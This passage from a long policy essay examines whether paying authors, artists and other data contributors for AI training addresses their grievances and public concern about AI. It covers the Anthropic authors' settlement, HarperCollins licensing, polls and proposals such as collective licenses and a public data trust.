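Both teams recruited on Prolific, a website that pays people small fees to answer surveys. Its users are probably more interested in small payments than most people, and they may also differ in their views of AI. For *Hybrid Panels*, Romberg, Gummer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,201 German residents on the same site. While 83% said they would probably join an ordinary survey panel, only 69% said the same of one that also included AI models and used members' answers to improve them. Those willing to join the second kind already viewed AI more favorably than those who were not. A company that pays volunteers for data will therefore tend to attract people who were less opposed to AI in the first place.

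### The Anthropic authors' settlement

Writers covered by the largest AI payment so far had no chance to refuse the original use of their books. In 2024 the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. According to AP (2026), Judge William Alsup found in 2025 that training chatbots on copyrighted books was legal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and a second judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026.

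Anthropic is paying authors damages for downloading and copying two pirate collections. AP and many other reports describe the money as payment for using pirated copies to train Claude, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it used neither collection to train any model it has released commercially. The settlement doesn't license anything, and authors who accept the money can still sue over Claude's outputs and over anything Anthropic did on or after August 25, 2025.

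The settlement covers 482,460 books. To qualify, a book needed a standard book number and a US copyright registered by certain deadlines, which excluded many authors whose books Anthropic had also downloaded. The owners of a listed book could claim a share, object, or opt out and sue on their own. Owners who did nothing lost the right to sue over the past copying and would probably get no money.

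By April 16, 2026, owners had claimed 440,490 of the books covered by the Anthropic settlement, or 91.3%. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), a post on a blog that warns authors about bad deals, notes that average participation in class actions is below 10% by some estimates. The court called the response "overwhelmingly favorable". Anthropic told NPR that more than 91% of the authors and publishers covered had claimed, but the figure counts books. Only the author or the publisher needs to claim a book, so a publisher can claim one whose author never heard of the case. The publisher Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list. One commenter on Writer Beware thought far fewer books would have been claimed without the publishers.

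Even if every author had filed a claim, that would be weak evidence of approval, because an author who regarded all AI training as theft would have had the same reason to file. The only way to refuse the deal was to opt out, which meant giving up the payment to keep the right to sue separately. Only 350 owners opted out in time, for 1,802 books, less than half a percent of the list.

About a third of those who opted out have joined separate lawsuits, according to an earlier Writer Beware post. One group of six, including the journalist John Carreyrou, argues that class actions let companies settle valuable claims for "pennies on the dollar". The law allows up to $150,000 for each book copied willfully. Another suit, by 100 authors, estates and publishers, also asks the court to bar Anthropic from further infringement. A higher payment might satisfy some of these people, but anyone suing for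 damages has to ask for money, even if money isn't their main concern.

The romance novelist Courtney Milan calculated that after lawyers' fees of about $101.6 million and other costs, $1.378 billion remains for the claimed books, or about $3,127 each. If a publishing contract is still in force and both author and publisher file claims, they split this equally by default, so the author gets about $1,560.

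Authors who had disliked what Anthropic did now had a complaint about their publishers too. Bloomsbury's half comes to about $21 million, and when Victoria Strauss of Writer Beware posted the figure on social media, the replies were resentful. One author's publisher had failed to register three of her books, so she would not be paid for them, and it would still take half the money for the two it had registered. People in Moquegua and Tacna, in Peru, had fought similarly over shares of mining money.

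Some owners were content. The Writer Beware commenter's relative, a scholar with several books on the list, was happy that Claude was using the books to answer questions and that Anthropic was paying for the piracy. A few people wrote to the court in support of the settlement.

The plaintiffs were more ambivalent. In NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (2026), Graeber said he was proud that a "ragtag bunch of authors" had faced down a company like Anthropic, and he thought the money reaffirmed that piracy is a crime. But he had passed up a lot of work during the case and said he was "much poorer for this settlement". Bartz said the technology "is being used to essentially try to put us out of a job", and hoped the suit would be the first of many steps.

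NPR quotes neither plaintiff as objecting to the lack of consent, although its reporter mentions it when describing the case. This may only reflect which remarks the reporter chose to use. But a payment for past piracy could hardly have resolved Bartz's worry, since the court had found it legal to train on books that a company buys.

Authors were also treated unevenly during the case. Notices of the settlement reached people connected with 99.5% of the books, but the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel told the court that she had heard of it from a friend and that nobody had provided a Spanish translation. The judge allowed her to opt out late. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) reports that objectors got only a couple of minutes each at the hearing in May, though the written order dealt with their arguments at greater length. The author Shelley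 Powers, who had claimed a share, complained in November that the messages about payment were confusing and called the process a "continuous torture chamber" (Powers (2026), in *Anthropic Settlement*). Research on procedural justice suggests that such experiences affect what people think of whoever is in charge, which in this case was mainly the court and the settlement's administrator.

According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first payments were expected in the week of November 23, 2026, and would cover about 70% of each award. The July reactions therefore came from people who had been promised money but hadn't received it, and they may feel better or worse once they are paid.

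### Asking authors first

Unlike Anthropic, HarperCollins asked authors for permission to use their books for AI training. In November 2024 it began offering some of its authors $2,500 per book, their half of the fee, for a three-year license.

Reactions still differed. The children's author Daniel Kibblesmith posted HarperCollins's offer online and called it "abominable". He later said he might accept if the money meant he never had to work again, because he thought the technology was meant to replace writers. That would in effect pay him for his whole career, whereas HarperCollins was offering to pay for one book. The Authors Guild, the main American writers' organization, welcomed authors having a choice but thought the publisher's half share was far too large. These reactions don't show how many authors signed, and people who are happy with a contract rarely post it online.

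Several academic publishers made deals without asking their authors. In 2024 Informa, which owns the publisher Taylor & Francis, announced that Microsoft would initially pay more than $10 million for access to its content. Wiley disclosed a $23 million deal with a technology company it didn't name. Many scholars learned of these deals from the news and complained that they had no way to opt out. The publishers replied that authors would receive whatever royalties their contracts provided. Cambridge University Press asked its authors for permission.

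The lack of choice angered many scholars, even though most earn little from their books and want people to use their research, like the contented scholar in the Anthropic case. A royalty was a poor answer to that anger because they had seldom written for money. No survey has compared authors whose publishers asked them with authors whose publishers didn't, so the evidence for a difference consists mostly of public complaints. In those complaints, the people HarperCollins asked argued about the price and the purpose, while scholars at Taylor & Francis and Wiley also argued about not having been asked, a complaint HarperCollins had easily avoided.

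### Clearview's shares

Clearview AI could not have afforded to pay much to everyone whose face it had collected. People in several states had sued the company over its database, some under an Illinois law that requires consent before a company collects biometric data. In March 2025, a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement that gave the people in the database a claim to 23% of Clearview's value. The lawyers estimated this at about $52 million, based on a valuation of $225 million. The money is due mainly if the company goes public or someone buys it, though the plaintiffs' side can take a share of revenue instead.

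The attorneys general of more than 20 states objected because the settlement did not stop Clearview from collecting faces and because the people it had wronged would gain from its success. Someone who wanted her face out of a police search tool would be paid more if more police forces bought the tool. The lawyers who negotiated the deal could reply that Clearview, short of cash, had little else to give, and that a judgment for billions would have bankrupted it and left the plaintiffs with nothing.

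A restriction addressed this grievance better than a payment. In 2022 Clearview had settled a separate suit by the American Civil Liberties Union, agreeing not to sell its database to most private companies in the United States. The people in the photographs received no money from that settlement, but it limited who could search for them.

The case also points to a risk in proposals to give contributors a stake in AI companies. Shares suit people who want the company to do well and want part of the gains. People who object to what the company does may see shares as a bribe to stop objecting.

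### What creative workers say they want

For *Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (2024), Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues surveyed 459 self-described artists in 2023. They recruited about half through social media, flyers and personal contacts, and the rest through a commercial survey panel. Among other things, they asked what compensation the artists would consider fair if someone used their work to train an AI art model.

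| Answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| I don't need to profit, but for-profit companies shouldn't either | 22.8% |
| I would donate my work | 17.6% |
| I don't need to profit, but nobody else should either | 5.8% |
| I don't need to profit | 4.7% |
| A share of profits (three versions) | 24.7% |
| A flat fee | 11.8% |
| A tax | 1.3% |
| None of these, or something else | 11.2% |

Half of the artists in Lovato and colleagues' study chose an answer without payment, but they wanted quite different things. About 29% objected to others making a profit, while 22% would donate their work or didn't need to profit. Lovato and colleagues combine these groups when they conclude that half of the artists did not need compensation but cared who profited.

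Payment addresses the complaint of the 37% who wanted a fee or a share. The artists who would donate their work had no complaint about money. Payment might make matters worse for those who objected to companies profiting, since it would make them partners in a business they disliked. The tax was the least popular option, which is discouraging for its supporters. But the survey offered it alongside more direct forms of payment, and artists may not have realized that a tax could fund payments to them.

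The artists agreed much more about disclosure than about payment. About 80% wanted developers to disclose in detail which works they had trained on. While 62% saw AI as a threat to art workers, 45% saw it as a positive development for art, and 22% held both views. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein, 2025) reanalyzes the answers of 252 of the American artists in the survey and describes a group of 18 who considered AI both a threat and a benefit. These artists would donate their own work for training, but they thought artists should own the images a model makes in their style, and payment alone would not give them that ownership.

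All 20 people interviewed for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) wanted compensation, which seems to contradict the survey. But they design, write or program for a living, while the survey was open to anyone who identified as an artist, including people who don't depend on selling their work. Many interviewees employed by a company were content with their salary, but would want more if the company kept using their work after they left.

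Almost all of them also wanted to be asked, and some expected their answer to change. A software engineer was fairly comfortable with companies training on his code while the tools were weak, but said he would be much more reluctant once they could threaten his job. A novelist didn't mind training on work she had sold, but still worried that AI would one day write a convincing novel. AI has improved a great deal since those interviews, so someone who accepted $2,500 for a license in 2024 may think differently about the same deal at renewal.

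Pay also mattered less for work that people made for themselves. One designer didn't care what happened to the designs he made for his employer, but "would be mad" if someone profited from his personal projects. A platform that paid a single rate for all uploads would ignore this difference.

### Complaints that money didn't reach

People filed 54 objections and comments in the Anthropic case. Many were about the amount or about books missing from the list. Others asked for things other than money, including credit for sources in Claude's answers, an end to training on scanned books, and the deletion of Anthropic's models. The District Court replied that the settlement could not provide these.

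The settlement did address some complaints besides the lack of payment. Anthropic has to destroy its pirated copies, and owners can search a list of books to see whether the settlement covers theirs, which is more than most contributors to AI models can find out. For Graeber, the payment also confirmed that the company had done wrong. Damages paid after a court has examined what happened can confirm this, but a license fee for future use does not.

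A different payment could in principle resolve complaints that the sum is too small or that publishers take too much of it. When people object that nobody asked them, the timing of the offer matters more than the amount. HarperCollins could ask its writers because it had not yet handed over their books, but Anthropic could only pay for what it had already copied.

Paying for data does less to address the fear of competition. A writer who earns $20,000 a year from her books and loses a tenth of it to AI has lost $2,000 in the first year, more than her $1,560 share of the settlement. Compensating her for that loss would take a payment based on her income rather than on her book's inclusion in a dataset. Refusing consent wouldn't protect her either, because even if all her work were kept out of training, she would still have to compete with models trained on other people's novels.

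## Whether paying contributors changes public opinion of AI

The authors in the Anthropic case had money at stake, but most people will never receive a royalty or settlement check from an AI company. Payments to authors can improve the wider public's opinion of AI only if people are already bothered by how developers took the data (premise 1 of the payment argument) and news of the payments makes AI development seem fairer to them (premise 3).

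### Where opinion stands

In June 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, and has hardly changed since.

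Between Pew's 2025 and 2026 surveys, Anthropic agreed to its settlement with book authors, and the concerned share rose from 50% to 52%. This is only weak evidence against the argument that payment wins public acceptance, because much else happened in AI that year and concern might have risen further without the settlement.

In most other countries, people are more positive about AI. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults felt positive about AI than negative. In 25 of them, most adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives. Developers have paid few contributors in any of these countries, so people can feel good about AI without such payments. Payment might still raise opinion further, but it can hardly explain why opinion varies so much. According to Stanford HAI's *The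 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), people in Indonesia and China are very optimistic about AI, while Japan consistently has some of the lowest rates of agreement with a survey's statements about it.

Survey results also depend heavily on who asks and how. A survey by the AI governance nonprofit Fathom found that 40% of Americans were excited about AI, 23% were concerned and 35% felt both, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). Three months later, the excited share in Pew's survey was 31 points lower. Paying contributors is unlikely to change opinion by that much, so detecting its effect requires keeping the question and the sampling method the same.

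### What worries people

When pollsters ask about many possible harms from AI, privacy is usually the top concern or close to it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans what effect they expected AI to have in 13 areas. Negative expectations exceeded positive ones by 63 points for personal privacy and data security, the widest margin, followed by children's safety online (50 points) and jobs (46). In polling published by the advocacy group Climate Power (2026), data privacy and the number of American jobs had the lowest net scores, at −50 and −49. In a California survey by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the most widespread concerns were privacy, spam, misinformation and cybersecurity.

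Worries about privacy may include worries about training data, but they also cover stolen passwords, facial recognition, and chatbots that remember what people tell them. Paying novelists for their books or people for their old posts would address none of these. The YouGov poll comes closer to supporting premise 1, since large majorities in six European countries opposed training on personal data without permission. But people can object to a practice without it being the reason they are wary of AI.

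These polls also count how many people expect a harm, but not how much it matters to them. A father who thinks AI will damage privacy, jobs and his children's safety is counted under all three. If developers solved the privacy problem, he would still have two reasons to be concerned.

Jobs probably matter more than the rankings suggest. Pew found that 71% of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 61% to 73%, and the share more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% to 55%. This fits the idea that fear for jobs drives concern about AI, but the pattern doesn't hold at every age. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share more concerned than excited fell from 56% to 47% over the same two years, although slightly more expected job losses.

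Many people also worry about the pace and control of AI development. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans held that view. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, and people were much more worried about other people using AI to do harm. Paying illustrators would address neither concern. Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) describes a poll whose headline finding is closer to what procedural justice research would predict. If a legislature set a levy without consulting anyone, the public would have no more say than it has now.

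### An upper bound

These worries limit how much payment could do. Paying contributors can end concern about AI only among people who would stop being concerned if they no longer minded how developers took the data. By Pew's measure, 52% of the public is concerned about AI. If 10% of them would stop being concerned for this reason, payment could reduce the concerned share of the public by at most 5.2 percentage points.

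None of these polls measures whether paying contributors changes public opinion of AI. The closest is the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, which asked 1,041 people in 64 countries why the wealth from AI should be shared. Only 13% chose the reason that AI was trained on people's personal data without their consent, while 32% saw sharing as compensation for lost jobs and 46% said AI is built on shared human knowledge.

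The 13% could be too high or too low as an estimate of q. The survey recruited people online, two-thirds of them under 35, and its organizers say it doesn't represent any country's population. Respondents were explaining why wealth should be shared, not why AI worries them. The answer option also mentioned personal data, so someone angry on behalf of novelists might have chosen a different one.

The 46% are harder to classify. They also connect AI's wealth with the material that went into it, and counting them would raise q to 59%. But a person can believe that AI is built on shared knowledge without feeling wronged. The Collective Intelligence Project interprets the answer as a claim to a common inheritance, which calls for sharing the returns with everyone. Paying novelists and photographers wouldn't satisfy that claim, though a dividend might.

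The table shows what different values of q would mean for Pew's 52%. Its last column assumes that half of the people in question hear about the payments and that the payments satisfy half of those who do.

| q | Most that payment could convert | Concerned share left | Converted if half hear and half of them are satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6 points | 49.4% | 0.7 points |
| 13% | 6.8 points | 45.2% | 1.7 points |
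| 30% | 15.6 points | 36.4% | 3.9 points |
| 59% | 30.7 points | 21.3% | 7.7 points |

Chance alone can produce a two-point gap between two surveys of Pew's size, so at a q of 13% the realistic effect would be too small to notice. With Fathom's figure of 23% concerned, even the maximum effect at that q would be 3 points.

Assuming that half would hear about the payments may be generous. About two-thirds of Americans saw news about AI at least weekly, according to Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), but most of that news isn't about royalties. AI is also a minor issue for many voters. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) found that 16% of Americans named it as a policy priority, more than double the share nine months earlier. Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked it 29th of 39 issues, though no other had gained as much importance over the year.

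Payment could win more acceptance than the table suggests if it improved people's opinion of AI companies in general. The survey of Australians' trust in mining suggested that an industry's treatment of a few people can affect its wider reputation. A reader who learns that a company pays its authors might then believe its promises about safety. However, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) describes a survey in which distrust of Big Tech crossed party lines, and people who distrust a company may assume that it pays only because a court or a regulator forced it to.

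Contributors can also influence other people's opinions. Novelists, actors and journalists have large audiences, and if payment softened what they said about AI, some people who had never thought about training data would hear fewer warnings. That might raise acceptance by more than C × q. As in the quarry town, though, some of the gain would come from critics saying less, not from people learning that AI had become fairer.

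### Shoppers and paid artists

The most direct evidence on how outsiders react to payment comes from a study of hypothetical art purchases. Wang, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI and Artists*, asked 168 people on Prolific to imagine buying wall art made by an image generator. Each time, a person saw two pictures priced between $14.99 and $49.99 and could choose one or neither. The pictures differed in subject, style, print material and how the AI's use of artists' styles was handled. Either the artist got nothing, the artist got a percentage of each sale, the artist had received a flat fee for letting the AI learn the style, or the AI used no named artist's style. Wang and colleagues explained these four options in detail before people started choosing.

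This is a conjoint analysis, like the one on job seekers' data, which gives each feature a score. In an earlier experiment with T-shirt designs, the style of the Czech artist Alphonse Mucha added 1.16 to a design's score, while each extra dollar on the price lowered it by about 0.15, so the style was worth roughly $7.50 to the average buyer. Researchers can use the same method to tell whether buyers would pay more for a picture because of how the artist was treated.

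In a study by Wang and colleagues, buyers preferred pictures whose artists earned a royalty to pictures whose artists got nothing. They also preferred pictures made without any named artist's style. The score for the flat fee was positive, but too close to zero to rule out chance. In a separate question, 87% agreed that an artist should be fairly compensated if the AI uses their style.

The flat fee is the form of payment closest to what developers usually pay for training data, and it was the one that had no clear effect. HarperCollins' authors got a single sum for each book, as will authors in the Anthropic settlement. But the experiment had only 168 respondents and could easily have missed a modest effect, so it doesn't prove that shoppers are indifferent to fees. The 87% is less informative than it looks, because few people would say that someone shouldn't be "fairly" compensated. The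 question was also about imitating an artist's style, which many people would find more objectionable than including one picture among billions in a training set.

Wang and colleagues write that buyers have a "very high" willingness to pay when artists earn royalties, but they report the royalty's effect as a score rather than in dollars. Participants also only said what they would buy and did not have to spend any money.

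Even if real shoppers behaved the same way, they could buy a product without accepting the industry that makes it. Wang and colleagues compare their result with research on fair-trade coffee. Someone who pays an extra dollar for fair-trade coffee shows that she prefers it to the other coffee on sale, but she may still think that coffee companies treat farmers badly, and the label may even remind her of it. Similarly, a buyer who chooses the picture with the royalty may still vote for a candidate who wants to restrict AI.

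Many people who will never buy AI art have no objection to it, and they accept the industry in the sense that the payment argument requires. Boudreau found that most Americans use AI at least once a day, even though their opinion of it has dropped sharply since December. Purchases and use are therefore poor guides to acceptance. The shoppers were also told exactly how the artists were paid, whereas the public would have to learn this from the news.

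In a better test of premise 3, a random sample of the public would each read one of four randomly assigned accounts of how developers got their training data, then say whether they accept AI development. One group would read that developers took the data without asking or paying. The others would read that developers paid but didn't ask, asked but didn't pay, or did both. This would separate the effects of payment and consent, which real schemes tend to combine.

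The test would also need a group that read nothing about data. Suppose 40% of that group accept AI development, compared with 30% of those who read that developers took the data and 36% of those who read that developers took it and then paid. Payment would appear to raise acceptance by 6 points if only the last two groups were compared. But among people who had never heard how developers got their data, news of the payment would lower acceptance by 4 points, because it would also tell them that developers had taken the data. These figures are invented, but something similar might happen if a company advertised its payments to people who had never wondered about training data.

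### Support for making companies pay

Policy polls show that Americans like the idea of AI companies paying, though usually for something other than data. In July 2026 Verasight asked 1,000 adults which of seven AI policies they would want policymakers to adopt. The most popular, with 39.9%, was a tax on AI companies and data centers to fund a dividend for all Americans. Only 8.7% wanted policymakers to do nothing. Respondents would receive the dividend themselves, so its popularity is weak evidence about whether they want novelists to be paid.

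CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) describes a much larger survey. CSAIP, a group that develops economic policies for AI, tested 79 ideas with the polling firm Blue Rose Research. Respondents read one short argument for a policy and one against it, then had to either support or oppose it, with no undecided option. CSAIP reports net support, the percentage in favor minus the percentage opposed, so 60% in favor and 40% opposed is 20 points.

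After the opposing argument, 61 of the 79 ideas still had more supporters than opponents, and the top dozen had a net support of at least 40 points. The ideas tested included data dividends, which would pay people for the use of their data, but CSAIP singles out other policies as strongly supported: job retraining, compensation for workers affected by automation, a stronger safety net, and training, apprenticeships and care work funded by progressive taxes. Labor-market policies did significantly better than those on taxation, income support or the ownership of AI companies. These results fit the polls in which people worry about jobs, and they give little support to premise 1.

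The survey's format favors ideas that sound good in a sentence. When most ideas have majority support, an idea's rank is more informative than its approval rate. CSAIP itself says that a popular policy may not be effective.

Such polls are also difficult to use in defense of premise 3 because support for a payment can be a sign of resistance to AI. CSAIP found significant support for policies that hold AI companies responsible for the disruption they cause. But a voter may want a company to pay because she is angry with it, just as she may want a polluter to pay a fine, and she may be no less angry once it has paid.

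People's views also depend on who hands out the money. In the survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, 57% chose free public services and only 10% chose cash when asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs. But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67% chose cash sent straight to people. The organizers suspect that people want public services but don't trust governments to provide them, since 56% distrusted their own government and corruption was the most common worry about a fund. Someone worried about corruption might consider a levy fair in principle and still expect the money to be stolen or misused.

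### Data centers

Data center companies have already tried to win over towns with benefits such as the teachers' bonuses in Louisiana. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers and sided against data centers in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), which uses a count by CNBC. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

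The votes are weak evidence that the offers failed, because a measure usually reaches the ballot when many residents already oppose a project. Suppose companies make offers in 100 towns. The offers satisfy 60 towns, which hold no vote, and the companies lose 39 of the 40 votes held in the others. Someone who looked only at the ballots would think the offers almost never worked, although they worked in most towns.

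Companies may also offer the most where they expect the most opposition, which would make generous offers look as if they caused it. And an offer can change minds without changing the result of a vote. If a teachers' bonus reduced support for a ban from 75% to 60%, the ban would still pass. To measure the effect of offers, researchers would have to compare similar towns that did and didn't get them, including towns that never voted.

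The votes are also better evidence of opinion about data centers than about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to a data center in people's own area rose by 12 points after March 2026, while their expectations of how AI would affect the country hardly changed. People who use a chatbot every day may still vote against a data center if they think it will raise their electricity bill.

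People seem to care about the terms of a project. Navigator Research gave Americans an argument for building more data centers and then tested two replies to it. A reply that accepted more building, provided that companies protected consumers and the environment and paid their fair share, had a net rating of +44. A reply that called for slowing or stopping construction had +4. This may not show support for paying contributors, because the more popular reply combined several conditions, and "fair share" there meant that companies shouldn't pass their costs on to consumers. Respondents may have wanted companies to stop raising their bills more than they wanted to receive something in return.

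The offers to towns also differ from payments to data contributors in that they compensate residents for a burden they would bear themselves, while most of the public would receive nothing when contributors are paid. If residents who would benefit still vote no, people who would receive nothing have even less reason to be won over. But the comparison is loose, because a data center brings its neighbors noise and higher bills, and people reading about a payment to novelists have no such drawbacks to weigh against it.

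## Rules and institutions for paying and consulting contributors

Residents of the towns that opposed data centers could vote them down. A data contributor's chance to refuse depends on copyright and privacy law, and on whether any organization bargains for her. The law also affects what a developer will offer her, since an author who could win a lawsuit can ask for more.

### What developers may do now

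American courts have not settled whether developers may train on copyrighted work without permission, as Williams (2026) explains in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*. The answer depends on fair use, a doctrine that allows some unlicensed copying. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for it.

In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled that training was fair use. Judge Alsup ruled this way in the authors' case against Anthropic, but he did not extend the finding to the company's pirated library. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, mainly because the authors had presented little evidence that its model hurt their sales, but he wrote that copying for training would often be illegal. Each ruling rested on the evidence in its own case, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings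 to Case Records* stresses, so neither protects other developers.

In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that had used summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a rival search tool. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which a would-be direct competitor had used the material for a very similar purpose. The court stressed that ROSS's tool was not generative AI, but lawyers expect to test the reasoning on chatbots almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), the authors' group Authors Alliance criticizes the decision as a disservice to fair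 use.

The next major ruling should come from New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is considering the combined lawsuits against OpenAI. CCIA's *AI and Copyrights* (2026) sets out the technology industry's position that training is fair use. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, told the court that a robust market in training licenses already exists and that unlicensed training harms it. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both rejected this kind of argument. If Stein accepts it, every license a developer buys will help other owners argue that the developer should have paid them too, which would give developers a reason to avoid small voluntary payments.

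In the EU, the current dispute is about personal data. A company there needs a legal ground to use such data, such as consent or "legitimate interest", which applies when the company's reasons outweigh the interests of the people concerned. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would recognize AI development as a legitimate interest, so companies could train on posts, photos and voice recordings without asking first, though people could opt out by objecting. The European Parliament is negotiating the text, and Palstra expects a committee vote in 2027. The campaigners she quotes go too far in describing the practice as illegal until now, because in May 2025 a German court refused to stop Meta from relying on legitimate interest to train on Europeans' public posts.

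The British government proposed in December 2024 to let developers train on any work whose owner hadn't opted out. Of the people who answered its online questionnaire, 88% wanted developers to need a license in every case and 3% backed the government's plan. Creators had campaigned hard, so these figures reflect their anger more than public opinion. In March 2026 the government reported that it no longer had a preferred option, which left in place a law that exempts only noncommercial research from needing permission. That law covers only training done in Britain. The photo agency Getty Images dropped its training claim against the developer Stability AI in a London lawsuit because it couldn't show that the training had happened in Britain.

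In December 2025, an Indian government committee recommended a mandatory license that would let developers train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed, without letting owners opt out. Developers would pay a share of their global revenue to a single body, which would divide it among owners who had registered their works. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented and asked for a copyright exception that would let owners opt out.

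### Eight arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who sets the terms | Who gets paid | Can a contributor refuse? | How mistakes get corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual license | Developer and owner | Owners worth a contract | Yes | Renegotiation, lawsuits |
| Opt-in collective license | Collecting body and developer | Members | Yes, by not joining | Members' votes, sometimes a tribunal |
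| Opt-out collective license | Collecting body and developer | Members, and others who come forward | Yes, if she hears of it | Members' votes, late claims |
| Compulsory license | Legislature or rate board | Owners whom the payer can find | No | Rate reviews, courts |
| Levy | Legislature | Whoever the law names | No | New legislation |
| Public wealth fund | Legislature, then a commission | Every resident | No | Elections, new commissioners |
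| Public data trust | Trustees | Funds for creators or the public | Partly | Reports to the legislature, erasure requests |
| Community agreement | Community representatives and the data user | The community | Yes, as a group | Audits, mediation, yearly review |

Individual licensing gives an owner the most control, but few owners will get an offer. If negotiating a contract costs $200 in staff time, a developer won't license a book it values at $25.

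Collective licensing spreads the cost of licensing over many works, much as a bar pays a songwriters' organization once for the right to play thousands of songs. An opt-in license covers only members' work, so nonmembers can still sue a developer that pays for one. The Nordic countries have long used an opt-out version, in which a deal with a representative organization extends to nonmembers who don't object. This gives the developer legal certainty, but the organization represents people who may never have heard of it.

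Under a compulsory license that the United States adopted in 1909, anyone may record a released song for a fee fixed by law. Congress set the fee at two cents a copy and left it there until 1978, by which time prices had risen about sevenfold. A board now reviews the rate every five years. Finding the owners is also a problem. In 2021 streaming services handed over about $424 million in royalties that they had not matched to songwriters. Finding owners would be harder under a license for AI training, because forum posts often lack a named writer, while songs usually have one. Songwriters still decide who makes the first recording, a right that contributors might want too. The equivalent for AI would be a right to withhold unpublished work.

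CC Signals, from Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind the best-known open copyright licenses, are looser than any of these. They let creators state how they want machines to reuse their work. Verhulst's *A New Social Contract for AI?* treats them as a soft mechanism that can partly fill gaps in copyright law. A developer that ignores a signal may face no penalty except damage to its reputation.

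### A public data trust

One person who withholds her data has almost no bargaining power. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) therefore proposes a national trust, in a country with many AI developers, whose trustees would manage training data on the public's behalf. The trust would scrape the web itself and license the results to commercial developers for a percentage of their revenue. The money would go into funds, such as one that gives grants to artists. The paper's precedent is a Canadian levy on cassettes and CDs that goes to musicians.

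The trust could also demand audits or limits on access to a model in return for the data. Unlike most payment schemes, it could therefore bargain over harms unrelated to copying.

Users of sites that forbid scraping could choose whether to join the trust. For data held by companies such as Google, Chan and colleagues consider either inviting users to transfer it or having the government require the transfer, which would leave users no choice. The trust could still make leaving easier, because a person could send one request to have her data erased instead of tracking down hundreds of developers.

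A developer could ignore the trust and scrape the web. Chan and colleagues would prevent this with a law requiring the trust's authorization, or encourage compliance with a label like the one on fair-trade coffee. Either way, the trust would have to check what a model had trained on. It could plant secret markers in the data that make a model trained on it give a particular answer to a particular question. Chan and colleagues are unsure whether any marker would be reliable enough, and a developer could pass the test by training on the trust's data along with data it had collected itself.

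In a second check, the developer saves snapshots of the model during training. The trust picks some of them, repeats the training from each to the next with the data the developer says it used, and checks whether the results match. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps between snapshots and the developer used forbidden data in 10 of them. If the trust repeats 50 steps chosen at random, it has about a 40% chance of catching at least one of the 10. That takes 5% as much computing as the original training, which is a lot for a large model. Choosing the steps more cleverly would help, but Chan and colleagues know of no method with a guarantee. If nobody outside the company can see the finished model's parameters, the trust can't tell whether the model on sale is the one it checked.

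They also worry that companies might buy influence over the trustees, or that a government might press the trust for data for its intelligence services. They suggest making the trust as independent as a central bank, with its own share of the revenue. That would protect it from politicians but make it somewhat less legitimate, because nobody would have elected the trustees and most of the people they act for would never have joined. A trust in the United States would also collect the writing of Kenyans and Brazilians, who would have no right to representation on its board.

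### GovLab's procedure for a community license

The GovLab, a research center at New York University, has described in the most detail how a group might set its own terms. *Reimagining Data Governance for AI* (Verhulst, Zable and colleagues, 2025), written with the French development agency, divides the process into three phases. In one invented example, a start-up wants recordings in an African language for a translation tool.

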